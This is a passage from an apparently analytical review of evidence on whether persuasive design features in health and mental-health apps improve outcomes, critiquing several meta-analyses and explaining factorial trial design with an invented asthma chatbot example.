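Early reviews counted how often persuasive technology succeeded. Hamari, Koivisto and Pakkanen (2014), in *Do Persuasive Technologies Persuade?*, sorted 95 studies by whether their results were fully positive, partly positive, or negative or no effect. Most of the studies were about health, exercise or the environment, and the systems used features ranging from points and leaderboards to sounds and images. Orji and Moffatt (2018), in *Persuasive technology for health and wellness*, reviewed 85 papers from 16 years of research. According to Valentine and colleagues, 92% of those studies reported positive results, but success was not significantly linked to the persuasive principles the systems used.

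In a tally like this, a small study in which people liked an app can count for as much as a large trial in which people walked more. The tally also doesn't show how big the effects were. The lack of an observed link between the principles and the results is also weak evidence that the principles make no difference. If 92% of 85 papers were positive, only about seven were not, which is too few to show whether successful systems had different features from unsuccessful ones.

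### Ninety-two trials of mental health apps

Valentine and colleagues found 119 randomised trials of mental health apps, published between 2016 and 2022, and combined the 92 that reported enough data. These 92 trials had 16,728 participants according to the paper's abstract and 16,782 according to its results section, a negligible difference.

The apps reduced symptoms, with an average effect of *g* = 0.43. If symptom scores follow a bell curve, the average person with an app ended up with milder symptoms than about two-thirds of the control group. Because the effect is on symptoms rather than behaviour, it doesn't show what people did differently. The trials are also too old to include current LLM chatbots.

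Results varied greatly between trials, and about 83% of the variation was beyond what chance would explain. The kind of therapy didn't account for it, and neither did human support, since apps with a coach or therapist averaged 0.41 and apps without one averaged 0.44. That left much variation that persuasive features might have explained.

None of the trial reports named the persuasive principles in their apps, so Valentine and colleagues read descriptions of each app and looked for the 28 principles of the Persuasive Systems Design model. They found between one and 12 per app, most often five. They used meta-regression, which fits a line through the trial results, to see whether the effect size rises with the number of principles. The line was almost flat, with each extra principle associated with 0.01 less benefit, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

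The plausible range for the slope runs from a gain of 0.04 per principle to a loss of 0.05. An app with ten principles instead of five could therefore do up to 0.20 better or 0.25 worse. A gain of 0.20 would be nearly half the average effect of these apps, so the trials don't rule out a useful benefit from adding features.

The test for engagement was much weaker. About a quarter of the 119 studies reported no engagement data, and the rest used 25 different measures, including minutes in the app, logins and messages sent to a coach. Valentine and colleagues could compare only the 17 trials that reported the share of people who completed the programme, which ranged from 8% to 100%. They report a correlation of 0.21 between completion and the number of principles, but a table in the paper gives −0.12 for what appears to be the same comparison. With 17 trials, a correlation has to reach about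 0.48 to be statistically significant, so the test would probably have missed a moderate one.

They also compared apps that had each principle with apps that didn't. These are some of the results, with higher numbers meaning more benefit:

| Principle | Trials of apps with it | Average effect with it | Average effect without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminders | 51 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Personalisation | 46 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
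| Self-monitoring | 45 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Rehearsal | 77 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Rewards | 23 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Praise | 9 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Social role | 6 | 0.14 | 0.45 |

Apps without reminders beat their control groups by just as much as apps with reminders did, so the clear benefit of apps with reminders isn't evidence that the reminders helped.

Rehearsal looks more promising. The gap between 0.47 and 0.24 would be statistically significant on its own, but with 22 principles compared, chance alone would produce about one gap like it. In these apps, rehearsal often meant practising therapy exercises, so it may be closer to the treatment itself than to a way of persuading people to use it. Social role, in which the system behaves like a character, is the principle nearest to a chatbot. Its low average comes from only six trials, and the true effect could be anywhere from a moderate benefit to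 a moderate harm.

### Earlier reviews that disagree

Three earlier reviews used the same model and reached different conclusions. *Persuasive System Design Does Matter* (Kelders, Kok and colleagues, 2012) covers online programmes for chronic illness, lifestyle and mental health. *Exploring the Role of Persuasive Design in Unguided Internet-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* (McCall, Hadjistavropoulos and Sundström, 2021) covers cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) programmes that people work through without a therapist. CBT helps people change unhelpful thoughts and habits. *Smartphone apps for depression and anxiety* (Wu, Scult and colleagues, 2021) covers apps for people who already had symptoms.

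| Review | Evidence | Measure | What each extra feature went with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelders and colleagues | 83 programmes | Share of people who used the programme as intended | 9 percentage points more for dialogue support, no clear link for primary task or social support |
| McCall and colleagues | 46 trials | Symptoms | 0.04 more benefit for depression, 0.03 for anxiety (could be chance) |
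| Wu and colleagues | 25 studies, 15 of them randomised | Symptoms | 0.045 more benefit |
| Wu and colleagues | The same studies | Completing the study | Lower completion |
| Valentine and colleagues | 92 trials | Symptoms | 0.01 less benefit (could be chance) |

Kelders and colleagues measured engagement, so their result doesn't conflict with finding no link between the number of persuasive features and symptom improvement. Reminders and suggestions might keep people using a programme without making it more effective. Contact with a counsellor and frequent updates also predicted better use. But the statistical model had 16 variables for only 83 programmes, so it may have fitted chance patterns in the data.

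McCall and colleagues warn that a meta-regression can't show cause. This matters for their depression analysis, because 12 of its 37 comparisons tested just two programmes. Seven tested MoodGym, in which they found one principle, and five tested Deprexis, in which they found five principles. If Deprexis simply contains better therapy, the resulting difference would look like an effect of its four extra principles. McCall and colleagues also tested only the total number of principles, because they had too few trials to test each group of principles separately. Valentine and colleagues were therefore wrong to cite the result later as support for primary task principles in particular.

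In the review by Wu and colleagues, people were less likely to complete studies of apps with more features, although those apps reduced symptoms more. Wu and colleagues had expected more features to increase completion and so reduce symptoms. They considered whether people had left because they got better sooner, but further analyses didn't support this. Completing a study is a poor measure of using an app, since someone may open it every evening and never fill in the last questionnaire. Kelders and colleagues excluded studies that didn't distinguish study completion from app use.

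The difference between the two estimates for symptoms could be due to chance, because both are uncertain. McCall and colleagues' estimate, a gain of 0.04 per principle, is at the edge of the range consistent with Valentine and colleagues' results.

### Steps, vegetables and sleep

Other recent reviews cover measures closer to a designer's target behaviour. *A systematic umbrella review and meta-meta-analysis of eHealth and mHealth interventions* (Singh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) pooled 47 meta-analyses of apps, websites and text messages for adults. Together these contained 507 randomised trials and 206,873 people.

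| Measure | Average change compared with control groups | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Steps per day | +1,329 | 594 to 2,066 |
| Moderate to vigorous activity per week | +55 minutes | 14 to 96 |
| Fruit and vegetables per day | +0.57 servings | 0.11 to 1.02 |
| Sleep quality (effect size) | 0.56 | 0.40 to 0.72 |

The gain in steps is much larger than in the Fitbit trial, but that trial compared prompts with an app people already had, while many of the other trials compared a programme with little or nothing. The average may also be too high, because Singh and colleagues rated 27 of the 47 meta-analyses as critically low in quality, and the flaws in those analyses carry over into the pooled result.

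Evidence that the changes last is weaker. After the programmes ended, participants were still taking an estimated 752 more steps a day than the control groups across five trials, but this difference could be due to chance. The gain in moderate to vigorous activity was also uncertain. A combined measure of total activity gave stronger evidence of a lasting effect, with an effect size of 0.29 across 25 trials.

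Effects in young people were smaller. HealthDay (2025) reports on another review from Singh's team, covering 440 trials with children and teenagers. The average effect was 0.18 for moderate to vigorous activity and 0.11 for fruit and vegetable intake, while the results for sleep and sitting time could have been due to chance. Programmes shorter than eight weeks increased moderate to vigorous activity more than longer ones, perhaps because the novelty wore off.

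These reviews are good evidence that digital programmes can change behaviour, but they don't isolate the effect of persuasive features. Their comparisons between kinds of programme are also hard to interpret. In the adult review, website programmes added 2,185 steps a day and app programmes added 911. The figure for people with overweight or obesity was also 2,185, so the two matching figures probably come from the same meta-analysis. The larger gain could be due to the websites, the participants or something else about those trials.

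In *Digital Interventions Targeting Healthy and Sustainable Eating Behavior*, Vanwinkelen, Spruyt and Smits (2026) coded the behaviour change techniques in studies of programmes that encouraged people to eat more plants or less meat. Each programme used between one and 21 techniques. The average effect was *d* = 0.33, and most of the studies relied on people's own reports of what they ate.

Programmes with goals and planning had an average effect of 0.31, compared with 0.37 for those without. Programmes with feedback and monitoring and those without both averaged 0.33. These results are discouraging because most coaching apps centre on these techniques, although other differences between the programmes may have hidden a benefit.

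Prompts and cues were the exception. Programmes that used them had an average effect of 0.58, compared with 0.30 for the rest. Only six programmes used them, and Vanwinkelen and colleagues report their average inconsistently, as 0.58 with a range that includes zero and as 0.62 with a range that doesn't. They also calculated that the true effect of a new programme would probably fall between −0.21 and 0.87, so a designer who copied the typical programme could get anything from a slight deterioration to a large improvement.

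### What a count can miss

Counting features assumes that different people would count the same ones. The table shows how often each team found four of the principles.

| Principle | Kelders and colleagues | McCall and colleagues | Wu and colleagues | Valentine and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailoring | 88% | 5% | 40% | 3% |
| Rehearsal | 2% | 68% | 40% | 84% |
| Reminders | 74% | 35% | 50% | 55% |
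| Praise | 0% | 22% | 23% | 10% |

The teams studied different programmes, but that can't plausibly explain all of this. Kelders and colleagues found no rehearsal in any of their 48 mental health programmes, although practising skills is a standard part of CBT. They suggest rehearsal may have been so obvious that nobody described it. Two coders on their team agreed almost perfectly on the ten programmes they both coded, so coders can be consistent with each other and still follow rules that another team wouldn't.

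Even within one team, a principle can cover very different things. Tunnelling should be step by step, but Valentine and colleagues' example of it is an app whose modules people could open "in any order". McCall and colleagues left tunnelling out of their totals because other researchers had argued that people prefer to choose their own route.

Coding mistakes make a real relationship look weaker. If half of the variation in the counts came from random errors, a true gain of 0.04 per principle would appear as about 0.02. The coders could not try many of the apps, so they worked mostly from published descriptions, which may omit reminders or mention a feature that hardly anyone saw.

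Counting features also ignores their quality. An app that sends reminders at three in the morning gets the same point for them as one that waits until the user is free. Some features are also too common to test. Tunnelling appeared in 81 of the 92 trials that Valentine and colleagues combined, which left 11 for comparison. The average effect without it could be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.87.

Differences between trials can hide an effect of persuasive features or make one appear where there is none. Suppose a simple app with three features beats a waiting list by 0.5, and an elaborate app with nine features beats an information website by 0.3. Judging by the number of features alone, the six extra ones seem to have reduced the benefit, but the second app may only have been tested against a stronger comparison. McCall and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis of CBT for social anxiety delivered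 without a therapist, in which the average effect was 0.78 against passive control groups and 0.19 against active ones. In their own analysis of depression trials, the type of control group made no clear difference.

The same problem could explain the positive result in Wu and colleagues' review. They counted how many more features an app had than its control condition. This difference is largest when the control group gets nothing, which is also when an app often looks most effective. They adjusted for the type of control group when they analysed completion, but do not report doing so for symptoms.

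Valentine and colleagues think it unlikely that persuasive design has no effect, given how much design shapes the way people use technology, and they blame poor reporting and measurement for the failure to find one. Some features may help, but that doesn't mean more features help more. A user who already gets a well-timed reminder may gain little from a badge, and each added feature takes some of her attention. What keeps people using an app may also differ from what helps them get better. Valentine and colleagues acknowledge this, and found no significant link between programme completion and symptoms in their 17 trials.

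Assigning features at random avoids the coding problems, but neither the randomly assigned prompts in the Fitbit trial nor the LLM coach in Bloom clearly increased activity. Valentine and colleagues' review may therefore have found no link between more features and more change partly because of poor measurement and partly because many features add little.

### Testing one pattern inside an app

Lehto and Oinas-Kukkonen (2011) reviewed alcohol and smoking websites and called for research on how persuasive features work "either in isolation or collectively". A factorial trial can test both. Researchers build every combination of the features they want to study and randomly assign each person to one.

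Suppose the asthma clinic wants to know whether its chatbot should send reminders and whether it should ask patients to plan where they will keep their inhaler. It makes four versions and gives each to 100 patients. These invented results are the average number of doses taken per week, out of 14:

| | No reminders | Reminders |
|---|---|---|
| No planning | 8.0 | 8.4 |
| Planning | 8.2 | 9.8 |

To find the average effect of reminders, the clinic compares the two columns:

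[(8.4 − 8.0) + (9.8 − 8.2)] / 2 = 1.0 dose a week.

Planning is equally common in both columns, so it can't account for the difference. Comparing the rows in the same way gives a difference of 0.8 doses for planning. Both comparisons use all 400 patients, with 200 on each side. If the clinic adds praise as a third pattern, it needs eight versions but still only 400 patients. Each version would have 50 patients, and each comparison would still have 200 on each side. Three separate trials of the same precision would need 1,200 patients.

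In the table, the patterns also seem to work better together. Reminders added 0.4 doses without planning and 1.6 with it, perhaps because a reminder is more useful to someone whose inhaler is within reach. But the extra benefit of combining patterns is much harder to measure than the effect of a single one. If the standard deviation is 4 doses, the average effect of reminders is probably between 0.2 and 1.8 doses, while the extra benefit of combining them with planning, 1.2 doses, could be anywhere from −0.4 to 2.8. To estimate that benefit as precisely as the effect of reminders, the clinic would need four times as many patients.

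The experiment with Alex, the charity's chatbot, used this design, testing eight versions that covered every combination of three pairs of traits. Other experiments have varied a single feature. Vanwinkelen and colleagues describe a study of games for children and their parents, in which only games that included action planning improved the children's diets. In another study they describe, people who tracked what they ate as a group increased their fruit and vegetable intake more than people who tracked it alone. Wu and colleagues mention a comparison of two versions of an anxiety app, in which adding game features increased engagement.

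Paay and colleagues tested each feature of their voice assistant separately. Those tests can show whether praise helps by itself, but not whether it still helps when the assistant already makes suggestions. A designer deciding whether to add praise to a finished product usually needs to know how it works alongside the existing features, and would have to compare suggestions alone with suggestions plus praise.

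Switching a pattern off is harder in an LLM chatbot than in a scripted one, because the model may praise people even without an instruction to do so. If praise appears in 85% of relevant replies with the instruction and 60% without it, the groups differ by only 25 percentage points. The trial might then show only about a quarter of the effect of always praising people compared with never praising them. The clinic would have to check the transcripts from both groups before concluding that praise doesn't work.
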